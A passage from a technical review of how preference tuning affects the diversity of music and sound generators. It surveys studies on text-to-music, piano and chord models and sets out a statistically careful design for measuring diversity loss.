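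Diversity fell most when the reward was per-song FAD, computed with the generator's own autoencoder against the training music. The CLAP-based Vendi score fell by 42%, from 12.23 to 7.06. The reward didn't use CLAP, so a shared encoder can't explain the fall. In a listening test with 21 raters, this tuned model still won 61% of 420 comparisons with the untuned model, but the raters compared single five-second excerpts, which couldn't reveal the loss of diversity.

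The run with only 10 sampling steps is some evidence that the lost variety did not consist mainly of glitches that tuning removed. Its clips got much worse scores from the aesthetics network, and its Vendi score was also lower. In this generator, at least one kind of poor quality makes clips have more similar CLAP embeddings.

The losses under the aesthetics reward held up when Bai and colleagues varied the prompts. They drew 1,000 random samples of 40 prompts and recomputed the Vendi score for each. An aesthetics-tuned model scored higher than the untuned one in 0.0% of the samples. Small changes are less reliable. Five of the per-clip and whole-set rewards raised the score by between 1% and 7% in the full evaluation, but two of those gains became losses when averaged over the small samples. The tables also give only one training run per setting, and a second run might produce different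 losses, so the gap between KTO and DPO could be partly chance.

### When the Vendi score is the reward

Using the Vendi score as the reward raised it by 40.84% but made the music worse. The average CLAP similarity between clip and prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.142, and the aesthetics score dropped for 79% of prompts. CLAP-based FAD against the training music rose from 0.107 to 0.546. A generator can evidently raise its Vendi score by making clips that don't match their prompts or resemble human music.

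To prevent this, Bai and colleagues chose between the Vendi and aesthetics rewards at random at each training step. They say the resulting model produces diverse, high-quality music. Compared with the untuned model, its Vendi score was 11% higher and its aesthetics score was about the same, with a win rate of 52%. However, its clips matched their prompts slightly less well, and its FAD was still twice as high, at 0.224. The listening test didn't include this model, so it is unknown whether its extra variety is musical. Cideron and colleagues' diversity reward raised the diversity score more than the audible variety, which is a reason for caution.

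### SMART: a piano model pushed too far

Jonason and colleagues show how the length of training can matter. Their model generates piano notes, which a synthesiser turns into sound. The reward is an aesthetics network's prediction of how much people would enjoy the first ten seconds; the network comes from Meta. The prompts specify only a tempo and a time signature, so nearly all the variety comes from random sampling. The experiment is therefore close to a test of within-prompt diversity for a very vague prompt.

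They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that many of the newer audio systems also use. The model writes several pieces for one prompt, eight in this case, and the algorithm compares each piece's reward $r_i$ with those of the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Pieces with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, and pieces with a negative $A_i$ become less probable. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in score count as much as large ones. If four pieces score 7.0 and four score 7.2, their values of $A_i$ are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 5 and 9. The algorithm can therefore keep making one style more probable even after other styles score nearly as high.

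Fourteen listeners rated the tuned model's pieces, generated after 200 training steps, 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale than the untuned model's (95% interval 0.61 to 1.83). The untuned model averaged about 4.1. All the listeners worked in one university's computer science department, so other audiences might respond differently.

Jonason and colleagues also compared simple features of 1,000 pieces from each model. After tuning, the number of notes per piece varied less and clustered around 70. This is not entirely a loss, because the untuned model sometimes wrote pieces with hardly any notes, and even silent ones. Individual pieces, however, covered a wider range of pitches and loudness after tuning.

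Jonason and colleagues then trained for 1,000 steps instead of 200, and in a further run also removed the penalty for moving away from the original model. The predicted enjoyment kept rising. They averaged the piano rolls of 1,000 pieces to see how the music had changed. A piano roll is a grid of pitch against time in which a cell is filled when that note is sounding, so each cell in the average shows the share of pieces that play that note at that moment. The more similar the pieces are, the clearer the pattern in the average. The averages of the heavily tuned models showed distinct patterns, and they conclude that aggressive tuning destroyed the diversity of the outputs.

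The grids are measured in beats, so a tune repeated at many tempos would still be visible. If a model repeated one tune in every key, the pitches would blur but the rhythm would remain.

The weakness of this evidence is that it consists of pictures, with no numerical diversity score. One could be calculated from the same grids. If a share $p$ of the pieces play the note in a given cell, two randomly chosen pieces differ in that cell with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.18 when $p = 0.9$. Averaging this probability over all cells gives the expected share of cells in which two pieces differ, an average pairwise distance that needs no encoder. Pieces with more notes usually differ in more cells, so a fair comparison would have to account for the number of notes.

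The listening test showed that moderate tuning made the music more enjoyable, but it covered only the 200-step version, not the models with the clearest signs of repetition. The study also doesn't show where between these settings the loss of variety becomes serious.

### Live accompaniment: the same few chords

Wu and colleagues provide the most complete comparison, although their model generates chords, not audio. The model chooses chords in real time as a musician plays a melody, without access to the upcoming notes. After ordinary training on existing songs, it chose varied chords, but they often clashed with the melody. Reinforcement learning with a reward for fitting the melody improved the harmony, but the model learned to repeat safe, simple chords.

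Their remedy is to add a second reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. If $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that sequence $y$ is real, the extra reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}=-\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

The discriminator scores one sequence at a time, but it can still protect the diversity of the whole set. Because it keeps training on the model's latest output, sequences the model overuses earn less reward, even when each one sounds realistic. With equal numbers of real and generated sequences, an ideal discriminator's estimate is $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is how often the sequence occurs in real songs and $q$ is how often the model generates it. Suppose a chord progression occurs in 10% of real songs. If the model generates it 50% of the time, the estimate is 0.17 and the reward is 0.18. If the model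 generates it 2% of the time, the estimate is 0.83 and the reward is 1.79.

If the discriminator learned too fast, it would rate all of the model's output as fake and give the model no useful signal. After a short warm-up, Wu and colleagues therefore update the discriminator only when the average extra reward over three steps exceeds 1. That threshold corresponds to an estimated probability of about 0.63 that the output is real, so the discriminator improves only once the model has begun to fool it.

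In the table, harmony is the share of time during which the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi score of the chord sequences, with one sequence per melody, so it measures pooled diversity. The last column uses melodies from a collection that the chord models were not trained on.

| Chords from | Harmony, test melodies | Vendi score, test melodies | Vendi score, new collection |
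|---|---|---|---|
| Human songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 11.0 |
| Model before reward tuning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier reward-tuned system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 8.4 |
| New tuning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 8.0 |
| New tuning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 11.3 |

On the test melodies, tuning without the discriminator reduced the Vendi score by 29%. Adding the discriminator recovered two thirds of that drop and slightly improved the harmony. With a version of GRPO as the training algorithm, the score fell further, to 16.9, and adding the discriminator raised it to 26.6.

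Wu and colleagues also repeated the main training runs with three random seeds. The average Vendi score was 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without the discriminator and 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with it, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed.

On the new collection, the measured loss of diversity depends heavily on the baseline. The untuned model's Vendi score was 50% higher than that of human chords, probably in part because some of its chords were wrong. ReaLchords scored 49% lower than the untuned model but only 23% lower than human music. The version with the discriminator scored within 3% of human music but 31% lower than the untuned model.

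The embeddings came from a chord encoder that was also part of the reward, which makes the result less certain, but the average number of different notes per chord supports it. That average was 3.28 for human chords in the test songs, 3.22 for the untuned model, 3.18 after tuning with the discriminator, and 3.00 after tuning without it. The drop to 3.00 suggests that the model tuned without the discriminator had settled on plain three-note chords.

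Musicians noticed the repetition too. Twelve experienced players improvised with three of the systems without knowing which was which. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The players rated the version with the discriminator significantly higher than ReaLchords for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control. The questionnaire had no question about variety, so the evidence that they heard a difference in diversity comes from their comments.

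In this study, the model lost almost a third of its diversity when tuned without the discriminator, despite several common safeguards: a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row, and a bonus for keeping the next-token probabilities spread out. However, the coefficient of the first penalty was only 0.001, and the reference was a separate model that could see the whole melody in advance. The result doesn't rule out that a stronger penalty tied to the untuned model would preserve more variety in other generators.

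### What developers of song and sound generators measure

These three studies are unusual in examining diversity. MusicRL (2024) used three reward scores as its main metrics, alongside listeners' comparisons of single clips. It also tracked KL divergence from the original model, but that measure can't separate a loss of diversity from drift.

Herremans and Roy cite the success of MusicRL and the song generator DiffRhythm+ to support their view that DPO maintains diversity. MusicRL used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and none of its main metrics measures diversity. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) used two automatic aesthetics models to choose preference pairs. These models score one song at a time, so their scores can't show whether the songs stayed varied.

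Other song generators are tuned for similar goals. *LeVo* (2025) describes preference pairs for accurate lyrics, consistency with the prompt and musicality. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), music experts ranked four candidates for each of about 2,000 combinations of caption and lyrics, and the developers trained on the best and worst of each four. The experts considered musicality, coherence, fit to the instructions, vocals and sound quality. Neither these criteria nor the lyrics reward Gong and colleagues used for ACE-Step 1.5 gives a song credit for differing from the model's other songs.

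Some developers report side effects that could be related to diversity loss. *DiffRhythm 2* (2025) describes separate tuning runs for four goals and notes that optimising audio quality can make a song less similar to the requested style. *JAM* (2025) warns that too much DPO can pull songs away from the style and genre of the original recordings, and describes an extra loss that rewards reconstructing those recordings. If songs with different requested styles all drift towards one polished sound, cross-prompt diversity falls. But they could also drift in different directions, and a similarity score between each song and its own target can't distinguish these cases.

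The same gap exists for sound effects. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, tuned the sound generator TangoFlux on a combination of CLAP score, FAD and a comparison of sound categories, then evaluated it mainly on close relatives of the same three measures. Of these, only the Fréchet distance depends on the spread of the clips. It fell from 161.9 to 158.8 when they added reinforcement learning to a model trained on richer captions, but both figures have margins of almost 6, so there may have been no change. The result gives no sign of a large loss of variety, but FAD was part of the reward, and a small gain in quality could hide some narrowing.

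*Resonate* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO on another sound generator. DPO raised a text-match score only from 0.651 to 0.676, whereas GRPO, which trains on fresh output from the model being tuned, reached 0.737. This score and the audio-quality scores are computed on single clips, so they do not measure variety across clips. If stronger optimisation reduces variety more, as it did for the piano model, a finding that DPO is harmless to variety would not necessarily apply to newer methods such as GRPO.

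Developers may also exclude from tuning the prompts for which diversity matters most. According to *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), the team removed ambiguous instructions before reinforcement learning because they made the reward less reliable. Many different clips could satisfy an ambiguous prompt. Removing such prompts may protect the model's variety on them, since it isn't trained on them, or tuning on precise prompts may narrow its responses to ambiguous ones as well. Finding out which happens would require a test with ambiguous prompts.

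### How general is the effect?

The best argument for a general effect is that two unrelated experiments found the same pattern, which the theory of reward tuning also predicts. Rewards for single outputs reduced diversity in both the text-to-music model and the chord model. Most or all of the diversity remained when the training signal depended on how the outputs were distributed, through whole-set FAD or a discriminator.

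The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Jonason and colleagues deliberately trained for too long to see what would go wrong, and Wu and colleagues set out to fix a problem they had already identified, so neither experiment shows how much diversity a typical tuned generator loses. Bai and colleagues tried a wide range of rewards without looking for a collapse, so the 12% to 22% diversity losses they found with aesthetics and text-match rewards are the best available estimate for text-to-music. But these figures come from one generator, one encoder and a reward model trained on fewer than 2,000 clips. Reducing the number of sampling steps alone lowered the same diversity score by 29%.

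Favouring high rewards doesn't always make the output less diverse. When Kim and colleagues selected the best of 32 clips, the spread across prompts held steady or rose. But training that applies the same preference thousands of times may have a different effect from a single round of selection.

No result so far shows how preference tuning affects within-prompt diversity in text-to-music models. Bai and colleagues generated one clip per prompt, so their Vendi scores can't separate within-prompt from cross-prompt diversity. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) measured within-prompt diversity in image models as the average distance between 40 images for each of 40 prompts, using the same prompts for the original and tuned models.

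A comparison before and after preference tuning could miss diversity lost earlier in training. Many song generators are first fine-tuned on selected high-quality examples. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that some language models lose most of their diversity at that stage, while others lose most of it during DPO. If music models behave similarly, a generator whose output narrowed during fine-tuning could seem unaffected by preference tuning.

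## Designing a test for diversity loss

Suppose a developer wants to know whether preference tuning made a music generator's output less varied. A workable test runs the versions from before and after tuning on the same 200 prompts with eight seeds each, for 1,600 clips per version. Each prompt's eight clips form 28 distinct pairs, so each version's within-prompt spread is an average of 5,600 distances.

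### Prompts, seeds and settings

Half of the prompts should be vague, like "upbeat workout music", and half detailed, like "slow solo cello in D minor". The vague prompts show what the model does when many kinds of music would be acceptable, and the detailed ones show whether it can still produce unusual music on request.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) test image generators using only detailed prompts. Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts that explicitly name attributes such as an artistic style. They consider ambiguous prompts inadequate for detecting tuned models that converge on one high-scoring look. But a music model that plays bagpipes when asked, and piano for every ambiguous prompt, could pass a test made only of detailed prompts. The developer should use both kinds of prompt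 and report the results separately.

Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that author-written prompts can introduce selection bias, so it is safer to draw prompts at random from an existing list. One possible source is the 2,617 instrumental prompts that Huang and colleagues used, which ChatGPT had rewritten from MusicCaps captions. The developer should exclude any prompt used in tuning.

The empty prompt is useful because it shows what each model generates by default. It is a single prompt, so it needs more seeds, perhaps 100, and its result should not count toward the average over written prompts.

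Both models should use the same seeds. Bai and colleagues computed a seed from the text of each prompt, so every version of their generator started from the same noise for a given prompt. With eight clips per prompt, the developer can compute each seed from the prompt and a number from 1 to 8. Sharing seeds removes some chance differences between two diffusion models. It helps less with token models, where one different token changes everything that follows. The seeds should differ between prompts, because clips for different prompts might resemble each other if they started from the same noise.

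Guidance scale, temperature, number of sampling steps and clip length should also match. The developer should adjust all clips to the same overall loudness before computing embeddings. CLAP embeddings contain information about loudness, so a tuned model could appear less varied just because its clips differed less in volume. Changing the volume of a whole clip preserves the contrasts between loud and soft within it.

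### Why prompts are the units to resample

The 28 distances for one prompt are not 28 independent pieces of evidence. They all come from the same eight clips, and they share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. This invented example has five prompts:

| Prompt | Spread before tuning | Spread after tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset on a beach | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Workout music | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
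| Solo piano | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Techno | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Solo cello in D minor | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

The average change is −0.07. Suppose that, within each prompt, the changes for the 28 pairs of seeds have a standard deviation of 0.08. An analyst who treats all 140 pairs as independent gets a 95% interval from −0.09 to −0.05, which looks like clear evidence of a loss. Treating the five prompts as the observations gives an interval from −0.20 to 0.06, so tuning may have had no effect on average. More seeds would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of prompts.

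*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for how much such grouping inflates the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. In the example, $m$ is 28 and $\rho$ is about 0.62, so the design effect is about 18. The 140 pairs contain about as much information as eight independent ones.

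The size of the correction varies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for grouping made standard errors 1.1 times as large on one reading test for language models and 3 times as large on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling 200 groups of six comparisons instead of individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but didn't change the ranking of the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate based on 670 outputs from 52 prompts. The researchers hadn't kept the individual judgments, so they calculated the interval as if there were only 52 observations.

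For the music test, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each prompt and model, average the 28 distances.
2. Subtract the untuned model's average from the tuned model's.
3. Draw 200 of these differences with replacement, average them, and repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Taking the difference between the two models on each prompt removes the variation that comes from some prompts being vaguer than others. Miller recommends this pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, and considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average because the usual standard error of the 200 differences is enough.

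Resampling whole prompts avoids a bias that the stricter-looking hierarchical bootstrap would introduce into within-prompt spread. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the groups and then the items within each group. With eight clips per prompt, two draws pick the same clip one time in eight, and that pair has a distance of zero. The resampled spread would therefore be an eighth too low on average.

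Resampling prompts with replacement is a problem for the pooled Vendi score, because drawing a prompt twice duplicates all its clips. For pooled scores, the developer can use the jackknife instead, leaving out one whole prompt at a time.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that tuning was harmless, as Modrzejewski and colleagues point out for listening tests. To support a claim of no important loss, the developer should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. If that is 0.05, an interval from −0.03 to 0.01 supports the claim, while one from −0.08 to 0.02 is inconclusive. Either interval describes only this pair of models. A conclusion about the tuning method would require several separately tuned copies, since one training run may be unusual.

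### How many prompts and how many seeds

Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it reduces to

$$\delta = 2.8\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the models from prompt to prompt. Extra seeds reduce $s$, but only down to the level of the real variation in how tuning affects different prompts.

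The next table shows four ways to divide 1,600 clips per model. The inputs are invented. The true effect of tuning has a standard deviation of 0.08 across prompts, and distances for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.15. Distances that share a clip have a correlation of 0.25, and the two models' chance errors are independent.

| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Smallest detectable change |
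|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2 | 0.022 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.027 |

The first three designs are about equally sensitive, but using eight seeds lets the developer discard broken clips and still have several left for most prompts, and see when a prompt keeps returning the same clip. A pilot with 20 or 30 prompts would provide real inputs to replace the invented ones.

The pooled Vendi score needs more caution. In Ospanov and Farnia's tests, the cosine version had almost converged with six to seven photographs per embedding dimension. CLAP embeddings have 512 dimensions, so 1,600 clips give only about three per dimension. Their proof also assumes independent samples, and clips that share a prompt aren't independent.

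Equal sample sizes reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains that entropy-based scores such as the Vendi score are too low in finite samples. The shortfall is larger for the more varied model. If tuning reduced a repertoire of 1,000 equally likely, unrelated clips to 100, samples of 1,600 would give scores of about 700 and 97, and a tenfold loss would look like a sevenfold one. Reference-based measures also depend on sample size. Huang and colleagues found that MAD still ranked degraded music well with generated sets as small as 625 clips, though its performance varied with set size.

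### Comparing the models at equal quality

A tuned model's output may be less varied at default settings only because tuning acted like a higher guidance scale. In that case, users could recover the variety by turning guidance down. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) addressed the same problem in text generation by running each model at several temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. The curves showed whether a new model offered a better trade-off or had just become less random. By this test, ordinary language models beat the newer adversarial ones across the whole plot.

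*CANDI* (2025) calls comparing models at one setting the single-temperature trap. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) argues that such a comparison is unambiguous only if one model is better in both quality and diversity. Preference tuning often raises quality and may lower diversity, so models should be compared at more than one setting when testing its effects.

For music, the vertical axis can be a quality score averaged over single clips and the horizontal axis the within-prompt spread. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the curve in this way for generated molecules, with diversity computed from several samples under the same condition. Here is an invented result for three guidance scales:

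| Guidance scale | Untuned: quality | Untuned: spread | Tuned: quality | Tuned: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.40 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.30 | 7.5 | 0.18 |

At the default scale of 3, the tuned model has 40% less spread than the untuned model. The untuned model reaches the same quality of 7.4 at a scale of 5, where its spread is 0.30, so at equal quality the tuned model has 20% less spread. Both figures are worth reporting because most users never change the default scale, and the second shows how much of the loss they could avoid by changing it.

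The two models' curves may not overlap in quality. If the tuned model's worst setting sounds better than the untuned model's best, the developer can't compare their spread at equal quality and can report only that quality rose while spread fell. Running 50 of the prompts at four extra settings adds 3,200 clips across the two models, as many as the main test uses.

### Broken clips, prompt-following and drift

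Because glitches can inflate measured variety, the developer should apply the same quality threshold to both models and measure spread among the clips that pass. Shypula and colleagues did this for computer programs in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, using 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. Preference-tuned language models scored lower on an embedding-based measure of diversity than models fine-tuned only on examples. Among programs that ran without errors, the preference-tuned models also produced more duplicates. Yet they wrote so many more working programs that they scored higher when diversity and validity were measured together.

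A music test should therefore report the pass rate, the spread among passing clips and a combined figure. Shypula and colleagues' combined formula for programs can reward failures because it counts a working program and a failed one as completely different. A model that alternated between one good program and a crash would score about 0.5, while a model that always returned the good program would score 0. Their formula for stories avoids this fault by multiplying each distance by the quality of both items, so it suits music better.

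Filtering also leaves unequal numbers of clips, so before computing Vendi scores the developer should draw the same number of passing clips from each model for every prompt. If either model has fewer than two passing clips for a prompt, no distance can be computed for that model, and the prompt has to be dropped for both. If half of a model's clips fail at random, about 4% of prompts will have fewer than two passing clips from that model.

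Spread can also fall because the model follows prompts more closely, which is an improvement. For example, a model that used to answer half of all piano requests with techno should vary less once it stops. An adherence score, such as the similarity between clip and prompt in a text-audio encoder, helps to detect this. If spread fell mainly on prompts where adherence rose, better prompt-following is a plausible cause. If it fell just as much on vague prompts that the untuned model already followed well, something else is probably the cause. Keating and colleagues used standard errors that allow for grouping for their adherence scores, and the same precaution applies here.

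To recognise drift, the developer has to measure spread separately from distance to the reference set. If FAD rises and the spread stays the same, the output has moved without narrowing. However, an encoder may place all music of some genre close together, so a move towards that genre lowers the measured spread. Measuring the spread of human recordings from that genre with the same encoder would show whether it does.

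### Reading the measures together

Before generating any clips, the developer should name one main measure, such as within-prompt distance on the vague prompts with a particular encoder. If there is no real change, the chance that at least one of 20 independent measures crosses the usual 5% threshold is 64%. The other measures help explain the main result. The table lists the most informative combinations.

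| Pattern after tuning | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt spread down, cross-prompt spread steady | The model gives fewer different answers to each prompt | Spread at equal quality and among passing clips |
| Within-prompt spread down, cross-prompt spread up | Answers to each prompt have tightened around more distinct centres, as with stronger guidance | Adherence and the quality-diversity curve |
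| Within-prompt spread steady, cross-prompt spread down | Different prompts now get more similar music | Adherence, then counts of genres and instruments |
| Recall down, Vendi score steady | The output has drifted, or tuning removed stray clips that had inflated recall | FAD's mean term, coverage and the pass rate |
| FAD up, all spreads steady | Drift without narrowing | Whether listeners like the new sound |
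| Average distance steady, Vendi score down | Clips may have gathered into a few tight groups | Listening to the closest pairs |
| Spread down for all clips, steady for passing clips | Tuning mainly removed broken clips | Whether the threshold also rejects unusual music |
| Spread down with one encoder, steady with another | One aspect of the music, such as timbre, may vary less | Separate scores for melody, rhythm and timbre |
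| Spread down for written prompts, steady for the empty prompt | The narrowing depends on how the model responds to text | The curve over guidance scales |

These are the most likely interpretations, and two causes can occur together. A tuned model can, for example, follow prompts better and also produce outputs that are more alike, which would produce the pattern in the second row. A steady score is informative only if its interval is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful loss of diversity.

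### Keeping training scores out of the evidence

A score that developers used to tune or select a model can't also serve as evidence about that model. Modrzejewski and colleagues state this rule for learned judges of quality, and it applies equally to measures of diversity. The rule covers the reward itself, any score used to build preference pairs, and any score used to choose which version of the model to keep.

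Another experiment by Bai and colleagues shows that a gain on the training score can be misleading. They tuned a generator to bring the CLAP embeddings of its music closer to those of captions written by a language model. The tuned version beat the original in 99.8% of comparisons on that score. When they scored the music against human recordings from Song Describer instead, using the same CLAP encoder, the tuned version won 0.0% of comparisons, though its scores for aesthetics and text match did improve.

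The simplest safeguard is to set aside one encoder and one quality judge before tuning begins and use them only for the final test. They should differ substantially from the ones used in training. A second version of CLAP wouldn't be enough, and two aesthetics models trained on the same ratings may reward the same faults. The reserved judge should also set the quality threshold for broken clips and supply the scores on the vertical axis of the quality-diversity curve, because a model tuned to score well with one judge will pass that judge's threshold more often whether or not its clips have improved.

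Listeners provide the most independent check. Cideron and colleagues had three people judge each of 50 prompts. A test of that size would fit this design if the prompts were drawn at random from the 200 and the clips were matched in loudness. Answers about the same prompt are likely to agree, so the developer should resample prompts here too. Collecting more answers on new prompts would narrow the interval more than collecting the same number from extra listeners on the original 50.
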